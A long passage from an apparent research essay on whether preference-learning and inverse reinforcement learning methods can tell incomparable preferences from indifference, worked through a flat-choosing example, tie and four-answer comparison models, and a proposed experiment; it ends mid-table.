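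$$w \times \text{quiet} + (1-w) \times \text{light}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

takes one fixed value, and no achievable point has a higher value. So x is optimal for a person with weight w on quiet. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove the stronger result that, when policies may be random, the undominated policies are exactly those that maximise some weighted sum with positive weights.

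If a person follows one undominated policy in one environment, a single reward function explains everything she does, however long she follows it. An algorithm is also likely to find this explanation, since *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes weighted sums as by far the most popular way to combine several objectives in such problems.

If a person can't randomise between options, her choice may not maximise any weighted sum of her objectives, even when no other option dominates it. Suppose she scores flats on two objectives, and the only flats available score (6,2), (2,6) and (3,3). Neither of the others dominates (3,3), but with weights that sum to 1, its weighted sum is always 3, while the better of the other two always scores at least 4. If she takes (3,3), no weighting explains her choice. Her preferences may still be complete, though, because someone who judges a flat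 by its worse score would also take (3,3). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that an ordinary single reward function cannot express most tasks with several objectives. Failing to find a weighting is therefore weak evidence of incomparability.

### Three policies and several demonstrations

Watching her over several months can reveal more. Suppose three ways of searching lead to A, to B, or to a new flat C = (5,5).

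| Flat | Weighted sum | Best when the weight on quiet is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A = (6,2) | 2 + 4w | At least 0.75 |
| C = (5,5) | 5 | From 0.25 to 0.75 |
| B = (2,6) | 6 − 4w | At most 0.25 |

If she takes A in some months and B in others, no single weight on quiet can explain her choices, because it would have to be both at least 0.75 and at most 0.25. Indifference between A and B can't explain them either. Someone who finds the two equally good has a weight of 0.5, which makes each worth 4 and C worth 5, so she takes C every time. The undecided person ranks none of the three flats above another, so she may take A one month and B the next.

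When policies may be random, one set of positive weights explains all the demonstrations, however many there are, if and only if their average return is undominated. The weighted sum of the average return equals the average of the demonstrations' weighted sums, so it reaches the maximum only if every demonstration does. Here the average of A and B is (4,4), which is worse than C on both scores, so no set of positive weights explains both. If C were (3,3) instead, the average would be undominated and a weight of 0.5 would explain both.

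The same calculation gives her a reason to stop behaving this way. If she alternates between A and B for a year, she gets less quiet and less light in total than if she lived in C. If she cares about the yearly totals, she should therefore take C, even by her own incomplete preferences. The pattern is reasonable only if she treats each month as a separate choice, so a person who plans ahead might never produce it. Someone whose completion rule is to take the most balanced flat won't produce it either.

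The test also assumes that she adds up the scores. Someone who wants a flat that is excellent in one respect might instead judge each flat by its higher score. She would value A and B at 6 each and C at 5, and would happily alternate between A and B. An algorithm that can assign any reward to any flat will find this explanation. Replacing A with A+ = (7,2) distinguishes her from the undecided person, because she would take A+ every month, while the undecided person would still sometimes take B.

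A change in her tastes would also explain the pattern, and it can mislead the three-choice test as well. Her weight on quiet might be 0.8 in months when she works at home and 0.2 in other months.

### How noise absorbs the pattern

So far the observer has assumed that she never makes mistakes. Suppose instead that she takes A in 30 per cent of months, B in 30 per cent and C in 40 per cent. A common approach, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, makes the probability of each course of action proportional to e raised to its total reward. Let each point of quiet or light earn a reward of θ. A and B then earn 8θ each and C earns 10θ, so

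$$\frac{P(C)}{P(A)} = e^{2\theta}$$

When θ is about 0.14, this ratio is 4/3 and the model reproduces all three frequencies exactly. Under the model, the undecided person looks like someone who values quiet and light equally and likes C best, but fails to choose it 60 per cent of the time. More months of the same data would only make the estimate of θ more precise.

The fit is worse if she alternates between A and B and never takes C. If quiet and light can't have negative weights, the best fit is θ = 0, which means she cares about neither and takes each flat a third of the time. If negative weights are allowed, the fit keeps improving as θ falls, so the algorithm would infer that she hates both quiet and light. An analyst could notice the problem, since someone choosing at random would have less than a one in a hundred chance of avoiding C for a whole year. But no record can strictly contradict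 a noisy model, because such models give every action some probability.

Her choices are more revealing when one flat is better than another on one count and no worse on the other. With θ at 0.14, the model predicts that she takes A+ over A only 54 per cent of the time, but she always takes it. The error needed to explain her choices among A, B and C is far too large for her choices between A and A+. Ordinary behaviour may contain few such cases, however, because people seldom view a flat that is plainly worse than another on their list.

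An analyst might let the error rate vary between kinds of choice, or try to learn the behavioural model along with the reward. According to Skalse and Abate's study of misspecification, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that if an algorithm learns both from a single stream of behaviour and favours the simplest combination, there are always degenerate solutions that fit the data but miss what the person wants. In the flats example, "prefers C and often slips" and "cannot rank the three" can fit the same record, because the record doesn't show which choices were slips.

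### Changing the environment

Observing the same person in several environments removes much of the usual ambiguity about their reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer who can choose how actions lead to new states can recover the reward as fully as theory allows with only a logarithmic number of experiments. Cao and colleagues recover it up to a constant from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition for whether a given collection of environments is enough.

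All these results assume that one reward function explains the behaviour everywhere. An undecided person can break that assumption, and the resulting contradiction is evidence about her preferences. If she takes A when only A and C are available, and B when only B and C are available, a single reward function would again need a weight of at least 0.75 and at most 0.25. This contradiction can arise even if she always behaves the same way in the same situation, so random error is a less natural explanation than before.

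People with inertia could behave like this if the observer varies where they start. Suppose a person living in A moves to A+ when it becomes available but won't move to C. When she lives in B, she moves to B+ = (2,7) but won't move to C. Perhaps she has a single weight w and finds moving a nuisance worth c points. Her moves to A+ and B+ then require

$$c \le w \qquad\text{and}\qquad c \le 1-w$$

while her refusals of C require

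$$c \ge 3-4w \qquad\text{and}\qquad c \ge 4w-1$$

The conditions from her time in A imply that w is at least 0.6, and those from her time in B imply that it is at most 0.4, so no single weight and moving cost explain all four decisions. Strong loss aversion could still explain them. Moving from A to C gains three points of light but loses one point of quiet, so someone who weighs the two scores equally but counts losses more than three times as heavily as gains would refuse. The same holds for moving from B to C.

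The contradiction also disappears if the algorithm can assign a separate reward to every action in every state. It can then give a reward of 1 to whatever she did in each state and 0 to everything else, which makes whatever fixed policy she follows optimal. To find incomparability, an analyst has to restrict the reward function, for instance to depend only on quiet, light and a common moving cost. That requires knowing beforehand what she cares about, or at least that some options are better than others, as in the small-improvement test. Given that knowledge, changing the environment works much like changing the menu and can produce the forced-choice cycles described earlier.

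### When the behavioural model is wrong

A wrong assumption about behaviour can also make an indifferent person look undecided. Suppose C appears in the observer's database, but another tenant always takes it before she sees the listing. If she finds A and B equally good, she may alternate between them, and the observer will wrongly think she has turned down C. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, which found that mistakes about which options a person had can sometimes cause catastrophic errors in the inferred reward.

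In a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, wrong behavioural models caused large errors and more accurate ones reduced them, which is a reason to make the models more realistic. Researchers have added attitudes to risk and a form of impatience in which people discount the near future especially steeply. These additions change how a person acts on her reward function, but she still has just one. A model of the undecided person needs a set of reward functions and a completion rule, and an observer usually knows neither. An unrestricted completion rule can explain any undominated choice, so the model predicts little unless the rule is restricted.

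### Learning several objectives

Multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with a vector, but most of this work then combines the vector's components into a single reward using fixed weights. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) say they aim to recover a "reward cone", which is a range of weightings. Their data are comparisons between courses of action rather than demonstrations. They assume that one weight vector governs the person's answers, with Bradley–Terry noise, and estimate it by logistic regression.

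The method builds the cone by fitting weights to different subsets of the data and combining the estimates. If a single weighting produced all the answers, these estimates would converge as the data grew, and the cone would shrink towards a single direction. Its width would then reflect a shortage of data rather than indecision. The method's definition of success wouldn't reveal this problem, because it only requires every estimated weighting to be close to some true one. For a person who finds all weights from 0.45 to 0.55 reasonable, an estimate of exactly 0.5 would meet that requirement.

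Other methods learn several weightings but assign them to different people. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a vector of rewards that a whole society shares, and one set of weights for each cluster of people with similar preferences. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) do something similar with demonstrations in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. Their algorithm sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups, fits a weighting to each group by maximum entropy, and repeats until the groups and weights are consistent. They tested it on a small grid with ten simulated journeys by someone who likes walking on grass and ten by someone who likes walking on rocks.

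Given the months our undecided person spent in A and B, such an algorithm could infer two tenants, one who cares mostly about quiet and one who cares mostly about light. Two weightings describe her behaviour much better than one. An analyst who knows that only one tenant lives there might read them as the ends of her set of utilities. But the algorithm would give the same result for someone whose tastes really change from month to month, or for an undecided person who chooses by whatever is on her mind that morning.

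Shah and colleagues' algorithm also looks for shared constraints, places that nobody is allowed to go. It forbids a state that no demonstration visits if doing so makes the observed behaviour sufficiently more probable. In their test, it correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that nobody had happened to cross. The undecided person's choices could cause the same error. If the analyst allows for only one type of tenant, forbidding C raises the probability of each choice she made from a third to a half, so the algorithm might infer that she was never allowed to rent C and is indifferent between A and B.

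*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* comes closest to learning incomplete preferences. Its method fits a vector of rewards without assuming that the person combines them, so it can leave conflicts between objectives unresolved. But it needs people to say when they cannot rank two options, and a record of where someone lived doesn't include that information.

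## What preference learning can recover from comparisons

In preference learning, the designer chooses both the questions and the answers people may give. Most annotators can only say which of two options is better. Some can also call a tie, and a few can say that they cannot rank the pair. What a system can recover depends heavily on which of these answers it receives.

### Two answers

Suppose the person has to name one flat from every pair and, as in the assistance game described earlier, weighs quiet differently on each occasion. Benavoli and colleagues draw the weight from a beta distribution with mean t and strength s, where a larger s means that it varies less. They prove that when s is large, the chance that she picks x over y is approximately

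$$P(x \text{ chosen over } y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{v(x)-v(y)}{\tau\,|\Delta_q-\Delta_l|}\right), \qquad \tau^2=\frac{t(1-t)}{s}$$

Here v is a flat's score at her average weight, Δ_q and Δ_l are x's scores minus y's on quiet and on light, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same formula also describes someone with a single utility function v and noisy judgement, where the amount of noise (the denominator) varies from pair to pair.

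With t = 0.5 and s = 25, τ is 0.1, and the formula gives these predictions for A = (6,2), A+ = (7,2), B = (2,6) and B+ = (2,7):

| Pair | Lead in average score | Noise | Chance she picks the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A+ and A | 0.5 | 0.1 | Over 99.9% |
| B+ and B | 0.5 | 0.1 | Over 99.9% |
| A and B | 0 | 0.8 | 50% |
| A+ and B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 71% |
| B+ and A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 71% |

The Bradley–Terry model assumes the same noise for every pair, so it cannot reproduce this table. Under that model, the odds on A+ over B equal the odds on A+ over A multiplied by the odds on A over B. The odds on A over B are even, so the odds on A+ should be the same against B as against A. In the table, they are about 2.5 to 1 against B and millions to 1 against A. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves more generally that the model can represent a set of choice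 frequencies only if each option can be given a positive number such that the odds in every pair are the ratio of the two numbers.

Training returns scores even when no set of scores fits the true choice frequencies. The same paper proves that training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to those frequencies on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which pairs the developers show. If they show A+ with A, A with B, and A+ with B equally often, the best fit puts A at 0, B at 0.47 and A+ at 2.03. If they show A+ with A ten times as often as each of the other two pairs, B rises to 0.99 and A+ to 3.75. The predicted chance that she picks B over A rises from 62 to 73 per cent, although the true figure is 50 in both cases.

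Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the error. In a simulation with frequencies that no Bradley–Terry model can fit, the learned scores stabilized as the data grew to 131,072 comparisons, but the predicted probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the model was correct. The paper also warns that the model may be a poor choice when the better answer in a pair is an edited version of the worse one. A+ and A are such a pair, so the standard method may be poorly suited to the small improvements that help expose incomparability.

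A developer could instead fit a model whose noise depends on the pair. That model would reproduce every row of the table, but it would not show that she cannot rank A and B. If w is the weight she draws, a flat's weighted score is

$$w \times \text{quiet} + (1-w)\times \text{light} \;=\; v + \left(w-\tfrac12\right)(\text{quiet}-\text{light})$$

The last term might be a fresh decision about how much quiet matters, made by someone with no fixed exchange rate between quiet and light. It might equally be an error by someone who values the two the same but overrates quiet on some days and light on others. This second person is indifferent between A and B. Both people make the same choices with the same probabilities, so repeating the questions cannot distinguish them. Two-answer data can rule out indifference combined with constant noise, but not indifference combined with noise of this kind.

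### Three answers

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties long before anyone trained a language model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two extensions. The one by Rao and Kupper (1967) starts from the idea that a judge cannot perceive very small differences. If d is the lead of x over y in utility, x has to clear a threshold α to win:

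$$P(x \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-\alpha)}}$$

The chance that y wins has the same form with −d in place of d, and a tie takes up the remaining probability. Davidson (1970) instead keeps the Bradley–Terry odds between the two wins and makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of their probabilities:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}$$

The number ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues choose α and ν so that equally good options tie half the time. With those values, the chance of a tie falls to 11 per cent in Rao and Kupper's model and 30 per cent in Davidson's when one option leads by 3.

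In both models, a tie can mean only that two options have close utilities. That is right for A and its duplicate A′. But if the person also says "tie" when she cannot rank a pair, such as A and B, the models treat those two options as close in utility too.

Comparing her answers across pairs can still distinguish indifference from incomparability. Suppose she ranks A+ above A but says B ties with both. A tie model with a suitable threshold fits these answers perfectly by placing B halfway between A and A+, which makes B look better than A. Now add B+, and suppose she ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, but calls all four mixed pairs ties. By symmetry, the best fit gives A and B the same score, and A+ and B+ the same higher score. A+ is then as far above B as it is above A, so the model has to give both pairs the same chance of a tie. The best fit is 50 per cent for each, although she always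 ranks A+ above A and never ranks A+ against B. An analyst who checked the fit across all the pairs, rather than only the "tie" label on A and B, would see that no single scale works, as when improving both flats ruled out a threshold.

Withholding the tie option causes a different problem. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties (2024)* argues that if people would sometimes call a tie but have to pick, the learned rewards misstate how strong their preferences are. For example, if ν is 2 in Davidson's model and people settle each tie with a fair coin, the odds on x become e^{d/2} instead of e^d. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices will then estimate every utility difference at half its true size.

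Chen and colleagues built both tie models into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO measures an answer's reward by how much more probable training has made that answer. A win widens the gap in reward between two answers, and under the tie models a tie shrinks it towards zero. Ordinary DPO has to treat one answer in each pair as the winner, and adding tied pairs to it made the results worse in tests on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs did not worsen the results when the tie models were used, and it also kept the trained model closer to the original.

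However, these ties came from automatic scores, not from human judgments. For translation, the researchers generated 32 versions of each sentence and took the two with the closest scores on an automatic measure of quality. For summaries, they took the pair to which an earlier DPO model gave the closest scores. Both procedures pick out near-ties on a single scale, so the results don't show what would happen if the ties came from annotators torn between an accurate translation and a graceful one.

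Other developers disagree about the best formula but treat the label in much the same way. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback (2024)* found that adding some tied pairs improved reward models and argues that a special tie model is unnecessary. It also points out that a model trained only on ties could fit them by giving every answer the same reward. *Reward Lightning (2026)* does use a tie model, to train a reward model for generated video. It says the standard model often assigns sizeable differences to tied pairs, whereas the tie model clusters those differences near zero. Pushing differences towards zero would be a mistake for unranked pairs, because treating both A and A+ as equal to B erases the difference between A and A+.

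### What datasets keep

According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Paul Christiano and colleagues let people mark two options as tied or incomparable in a 2017 paper that many later systems follow. They recorded a tie as half a win for each option and discarded the incomparable pairs.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) showed people pairs of short routes taken by a delivery van on a grid map. People could prefer either route, answer "same" or answer "can't tell". The researchers counted "same" as half a win for each route and excluded "can't tell", though they note that those answers might contain usable information. After they removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

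Even the excluded answers might be weak evidence about incomparability. The participants had learned what every coin, roadblock and collision was worth in dollars, so they had the exchange rate that people lack when they find options incomparable. Someone who answered "can't tell" had probably failed to work out which route was better.

The same experiment shows how a model can predict a tie where people have a clear preference. The usual model compares only the money earned along each route. Knox and colleagues found that people also cared about where the route left the van, and that a model based on how far each route fell short of the best possible driving predicted their choices better. Two routes can cost the same while only one brings the van closer to its destination. An analyst who left out the destination would expect people to answer "same". The analyst might then mistake their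 consistent preference for one route for a bias, or their disagreement over other routes for indecision.

Recent datasets vary in the answers they allow. *Interaction-as-a-Judge (2026)* releases 6,858 comparisons between websites built by AI agents, with all ties removed. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Meta's language model Llama 3 as saying they discarded pairs with similar responses before using DPO.

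*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling (2026)* used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later, and preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 cases. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs that people had marked "much better", because "slightly better" answers were less consistent. This filter is a sensible way to get a clean test, but it removes near-ties, changes of mind and incomparability, all of which can make answers inconsistent.

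*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization (2026)* gives annotators four labels: one for preferring each answer, "Tie" for equally good answers, and "Both bad / cannot judge". The last label covers both annotators who are sure that both answers are wrong and annotators who cannot decide between them. Annotators judge one stated criterion at a time and put correctness first, which leaves less room for conflict between criteria.

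Discarding unranked pairs adds no false information, but it removes every comparison between the quiet flats and the light ones. Of the ten pairs among the five flats, only the three among A, A′ and A+ and the one between B and B+ remain. A developer could then add 100 to the scores of both light flats without changing any prediction about the remaining pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* measures how well a dataset connects the options, and its bound on the error grows as this connectivity falls.

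A reward model that computes its scores from quiet and light hides the gap, because fitting it always produces a weight for each. Suppose a developer fits such a model to the four remaining pairs, with a standard penalty on large weights (half the sum of their squares). Quiet gets a weight of 0.67 and light a weight of 0.40. The weights differ only because A has a duplicate, so the data contain two comparisons in which the quieter flat wins and one in which the lighter flat wins. The model then predicts that she would pick A+ over B 85 per cent of the time, although she had said that she could not rank them and the developer had deleted that answer.

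### Four answers

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* keeps the fourth answer and builds a model around it. Let δ_i be the lead of x over y on criterion i, and let δ̄ be the average of these leads. Each answer gets a score:

$$h_{x} = \tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i \qquad h_{y} = -\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i$$

$$h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha \qquad h_{\text{cannot rank}} = \gamma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}+\beta$$

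The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four answers' scores. The numbers α and β set how readily the person says "equal" and "cannot rank", and γ sets how strongly she responds to conflict between the criteria. With a single criterion and no "cannot rank" answer, the model reduces to Davidson's. Removing the "equal" answer as well gives the Bradley–Terry model.

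With quiet and light as the criteria, α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, it gives these probabilities (rows may not add to 100 because of rounding):

| Pair | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Cannot rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and A′ | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| A and B | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| A+ and B | 6% | 2% | 9% | 83% |
| A+ and A | 26% | 9% | 42% | 22% |

The first three rows are what an analyst would want. Duplicates are most likely to get "equal", A and B are most likely to get "cannot rank", and improving A to A+ doesn't resolve the conflict. The last row is less satisfactory. The most likely answer for A+ and A is "equal", because one point of quiet is small compared with α. If every point counted ten times as much, she would rank A+ first 80 per cent of the time, but she would still say "cannot rank" almost one time in five when comparing a flat with one that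 is quieter and otherwise identical. The paper acknowledges that this happens because the score for "cannot rank" rises whenever the leads are unequal, even if none of them favours the other option.

Fitting the model is harder than fitting a tie model. The loss that training minimizes in the Bradley–Terry model is convex in the difference between two utilities, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The paper sets three basic requirements for any four-answer model. A preference should be the most likely answer when one option is far better on every criterion, "equal" when the options don't differ on any criterion, and "cannot rank" when each option is far better on some criterion. The paper proves that with two or more criteria, no model that meets these requirements has a convex loss for all four answers.

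The trouble arises because the loss is not convex, as the flats show. Suppose she says that she cannot rank A and B. The loss for this answer is minus the logarithm of its probability. It is 0.25 if A leads by 4 on the first criterion and trails by 4 on the second, and also 0.25 if A trails by 4 on the first and leads by 4 on the second. Halfway between these solutions, A and B are equal on both criteria and the loss is 1.74, whereas a convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

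An algorithm can therefore stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The paper's bound on the error of such a solution includes a term that grows with the share of "cannot rank" answers and does not shrink with more data. For two criteria, the paper shows how to find the best overall solution by solving a finite number of convex problems. Finding an efficient method for three or more criteria remains an open problem.

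### When the fit is perfect

The paper assumes that each criterion is a weighted sum of known features. It concludes that, if the developer has unlimited, varied data and finds the best solution, the four answers determine α, β and the sum of the person's utilities across criteria. They do not fully determine the separate utilities, and what remains unknown depends on the number of criteria.

With two criteria, the data cannot show which is which. That is harmless, since someone can look at the flats and see which criterion tracks quiet. The data also leave the scale of the conflict open, which matters more. Add the flat C = (5,5) and compare two descriptions of the same person:

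| | A | B | C | γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First description | (6,2) | (2,6) | (5,5) | 0.5 |
| Second description | (5,3) | (3,5) | (5,5) | 1 |

The second description halves the gap between each flat's two utilities and doubles her sensitivity to conflict. Both descriptions give the same probability to every answer about every pair. But the unanimity rule leaves A and C unranked under the first description and ranks C above A under the second, where C is at least as good as A on both criteria and better on one. Under either description, her most likely answer about A and C is "cannot rank", with a probability of 41 per cent. A system should therefore rely on the answers the model predicts rather than apply the unanimity rule to the learned utilities.

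Doubling the gaps instead of halving them gives A = (8,0) and A+ = (9.5, −0.5), which makes A+ worse than A on light. An analyst who already knows that A+ is a real improvement can reject that description. The paper guards against this differently, by setting γ at least as high as its true value so that the learned conflict is never too large. With two criteria, any policy that is optimal for some positive weighting of the learned rewards is also undominated by the person's own standards, but the system may overlook other undominated policies.

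With three or more criteria, infinitely many sets of utilities predict the same answers. The model uses only the sum of the leads and their spread, and a rotation of the utilities can preserve both. Suppose the flats also have a score for closeness to work, and one flat is 3 points quieter than another but otherwise the same. Its leads are (3, 0, 0). One such rotation changes them to roughly (1, 2.7, −0.7), with the same sum and spread. The rotated utilities make a plain improvement look like a trade-off, and no number of answers would reveal the mistake. The paper's guarantees weaken at three criteria and are vacuous beyond that. It also conjectures that four possible answers can identify only a limited number of criteria, whatever the model.

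The developer also has to know how many criteria there are. The paper treats this as a mild assumption, since a developer can decide which criteria matter and tell the annotators. If nobody knows the number, the developer could try several and see which best predicts answers kept out of the training data. Finding the smallest number that reproduces a given set of rankings exactly is NP-hard, as is even deciding whether three criteria are enough, so no known algorithm does either quickly in every case.

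The model can distinguish indifference from incomparability only because the annotator has already labeled them differently. If she called A and B "equal", the fitting would favor utilities with little conflict between them. If she said "cannot rank" because she had not yet visited B, the fit would imply a conflict that may not exist. The paper explicitly sets aside such missing information and models only conflict between criteria. It contains no human data, only an illustration in a simulated grid world, so its usefulness depends on whether people use the two labels as intended. The experiment with dictionary words provides evidence that they do for identical gambles, but the evidence is less clear for other gambles.

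### Learning from lists of acceptable options

A person who may mark several options can reveal incomparability without a special label, as the experiments with menus showed. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) presents a method for learning from such choices. The method assumes that the person has several hidden utilities and marks every undominated option on the menu. It estimates both the utilities and how many there are. It represents each utility with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, so it also measures how uncertain each estimate is.

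*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes (2024)* describes a version in which the number of utilities is fixed in advance. This version works well if there are at least as many utilities as criteria the person uses, since a spare utility can duplicate another. The tutorial credits the general approach to Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), who used a neural network.

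In their paper on AI safety, Benavoli and colleagues simulate a person who has two utilities and accepts an option only if it is best on at least one of them. From 100 of her choices among 60 options, a similar method recovered both utilities, up to changes that preserve the order of the options. She made no mistakes and followed the rule the method assumed, so this was the easiest possible case.

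With real people, a developer would not know which rule to assume. From a menu of A, B and C, someone who accepts every undominated flat marks all three, while someone who follows the simulated person's rule marks only A and B. The two rules agree on menus of two, so choices from pairs cannot show which one a person follows. If a system assumed the first rule for someone who follows the second, it would wrongly take her rejection of C to mean that A or B beats it on both quiet and light.

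Indifference is a problem for this method. Its basic version assumes that no two options have equal utility. A noisier version allows equal utilities, and gives the following probability that she accepts both options from a pair:

$$1-\prod_i \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)-\prod_i \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\delta_i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here δ_i is how far one option leads the other on utility i, and σ is the amount of noise. With two utilities, the probability of marking both options is 1/2 if they tie on both utilities and close to 1 if each leads clearly on one. If someone finds A and B equally good and so always marks both, ten such answers are about a thousand times more probable under a sharp conflict than under a tie, so the method will infer a conflict.

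Menus that include A+ reduce this problem. The indifferent person drops B when A+ is available, so A+ must beat B on both utilities. Any conflict between A and B must then be small enough that one more point of quiet removes it. The undecided person keeps B even when A+ is available, which allows the conflict to be large. If the data include enough slightly improved options like A+, the method can find a tiny conflict for the first person and a substantial one for the second, even though it never outputs an exact tie.

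Some annotation work already collects lists of this kind. *PairPref (2026)* tests when AI systems should use what they remember about a person's preferences. Its annotators marked every acceptable reply out of four, and in 46 of the 395 situations analysed, at least one annotator found none acceptable. But "acceptable" means good enough, not undominated. If asked which flats would be acceptable, she might mark both A and A+ because she could live happily in either. A method that expects undominated choices would then wrongly conclude that A+ is not better than A.

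### Indecision in moral choices

Researchers have also modelled why people decline to decide moral questions, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. *Indecision Modeling (2020)*, by McElfresh and colleagues, introduced a set of these models, and *Who Gets the Kidney? (2025)* adapts two of its explanations. A person may be undecided because the patients are too similar (a difference-based explanation), or because both patients deserve the kidney or neither does (a desirability-based explanation).

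Neither explanation accounts for the undecided person in the flats example if an analyst measures similarity and desirability on a single scale. By total score, A+ has 9 points, while A and B have 8 each. A difference-based model therefore treats A+ and A the same way as A+ and B, but she finds the first choice easy and the second impossible. A desirability-based model also treats the two pairs alike, because A and B are equally desirable on that scale. The models could distinguish the pairs only if they compared the flats on quiet and light separately.

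The wording of the answer options also matters. *Who Gets the Kidney?* gives people the option to flip a coin, which someone might choose out of indifference, incomparability or a wish to treat both patients fairly. The researchers also tried answers that state a reason, such as "Both patients are too similar", but only with language models. An analyst would learn more from such answers than from a coin flip if the reasons offered included a conflict between things that matter.

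In the study, people expressed indecision much more often than language models, which rarely did. Newer models may behave differently. If they don't, developers who use language models in place of human annotators will lose most of the "cannot rank" answers, even when they offer that option.

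## How to collect data that would separate the two

No kind of data discussed so far rules out every rival explanation, but different kinds rule out different ones. A research team could therefore ask the same people several kinds of questions and check which explanation fits all of a person's answers.

The team could not hand out flats, but it could hand out passes that nobody can resell. A = (6,2) would become six swims and two films, and B = (2,6) would become two swims and six films. A+ = (7,2) would add a swim to A, and B+ = (2,7) would add a film to B. Some people never swim, so the team should first check that each participant chooses A+ over A and B+ over B. The reasoning is the same for passes as for flats, so flats remain the example.

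### Eight kinds of question

People will tolerate a lot of repetition. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, and twice per session in the larger study. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeats less noticeable. A combined study could use the same timetable.

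| Part | What the participant does | Rival explanation it excludes | Closest published test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improvements to both options | Compares A+ with B, and B+ with A | Indifference, and a threshold that is constant or fixed for each option | Sautua, improving one option only |
| Chain of improvements | Compares A, A+ and A++ = (8,2) with B | A constant threshold | Cettolin and Riedl |
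| Accepting several | Marks every flat she would take from A, A+ and B | A strict preference for the one flat she would have named | Bouacida; Gerasimou |
| Four answers | Says which is better, that they are equal, or that she cannot rank them | A tie that she recognises as a tie | Nielsen and Rigotti |
| Priced deferral | Chooses now or pays to choose later, and also sees each flat alone | Indifference, and dislike of the flats | Costa-Gomes and colleagues |
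| Later offer to switch | Receives A or B by lot, then may switch to an improved version of either | A general reluctance to switch | Sautua; Maltz and Romagnoli |
| Repeats after a delay | Answers the same questions over two weeks | A single slip or passing mood | Boerstler and colleagues |
| Compromise option | Chooses from A, B and C = (5,5) on several occasions | One fixed exchange rate, if she takes A and B but not C | None, only the calculation with three policies |

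Published experiments have tried seven of the eight parts in some form, mostly one or two at a time. Gerasimou's free treatment combined two by letting subjects mark several gift cards or pay to decline. Improving both options in turn for the same person, offering the compromise, and running all the parts together are still proposals.

A change of taste between questions could look like incomparability, so the team should show the two improved pairs on one screen at least once, as Halevy and colleagues did with their three questions. The deferral fee also has to be large enough to notice, unlike the one in the second headset experiment, which cost people half a penny on average. If the new study offered deferral on only eight menus and always paid out on one of them, a 50p fee would cost about 6p per deferral on average, and fewer people would defer just to avoid thinking.

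A second group should answer only forced choices. In the pilot study for *Indecision Modeling*, 62 people could let a coin decide who received a kidney, while 60 others had to choose. The paper explains the purpose of the forced-choice group with a hypothetical vote. When everyone must choose, X beats Y by 10 to 6. When people may say they are undecided, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 are undecided. X's lead in the first vote therefore comes from undecided people, most of whom chose X when they had to pick.

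### What four people would answer

Suppose four people take part and make no slips:

- The indifferent person adds up the two scores, so A and B tie at 8.
- The undecided person has no exchange rate between the two scores.
- The person with a detection threshold has the single scale used earlier, with A at 8, B at 8.6 and A+ at 9.2, and misses any difference of 1 or less. Put B+ at 9.8 on that scale, and A++ and C at 10.4.
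- The person who finds the comparison hard also adds up the scores, so her preferences are complete and A and B tie for her too. But she struggles to set a gain on one score against a loss on the other.

The last person needs an exact rule. If one flat leads by g points on one score and trails by l on the other, suppose she can tell that it is better only when

$$\frac{g-l}{g+l} \ge 0.4$$

This is a simple case of Flanigan and Si's rule for defining conflict. She can tell for C and A, because the fraction is 2/4, but not for A+ and B, where it is only 1/9.

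| Question | Indifferent | Undecided | Threshold | Finds it hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
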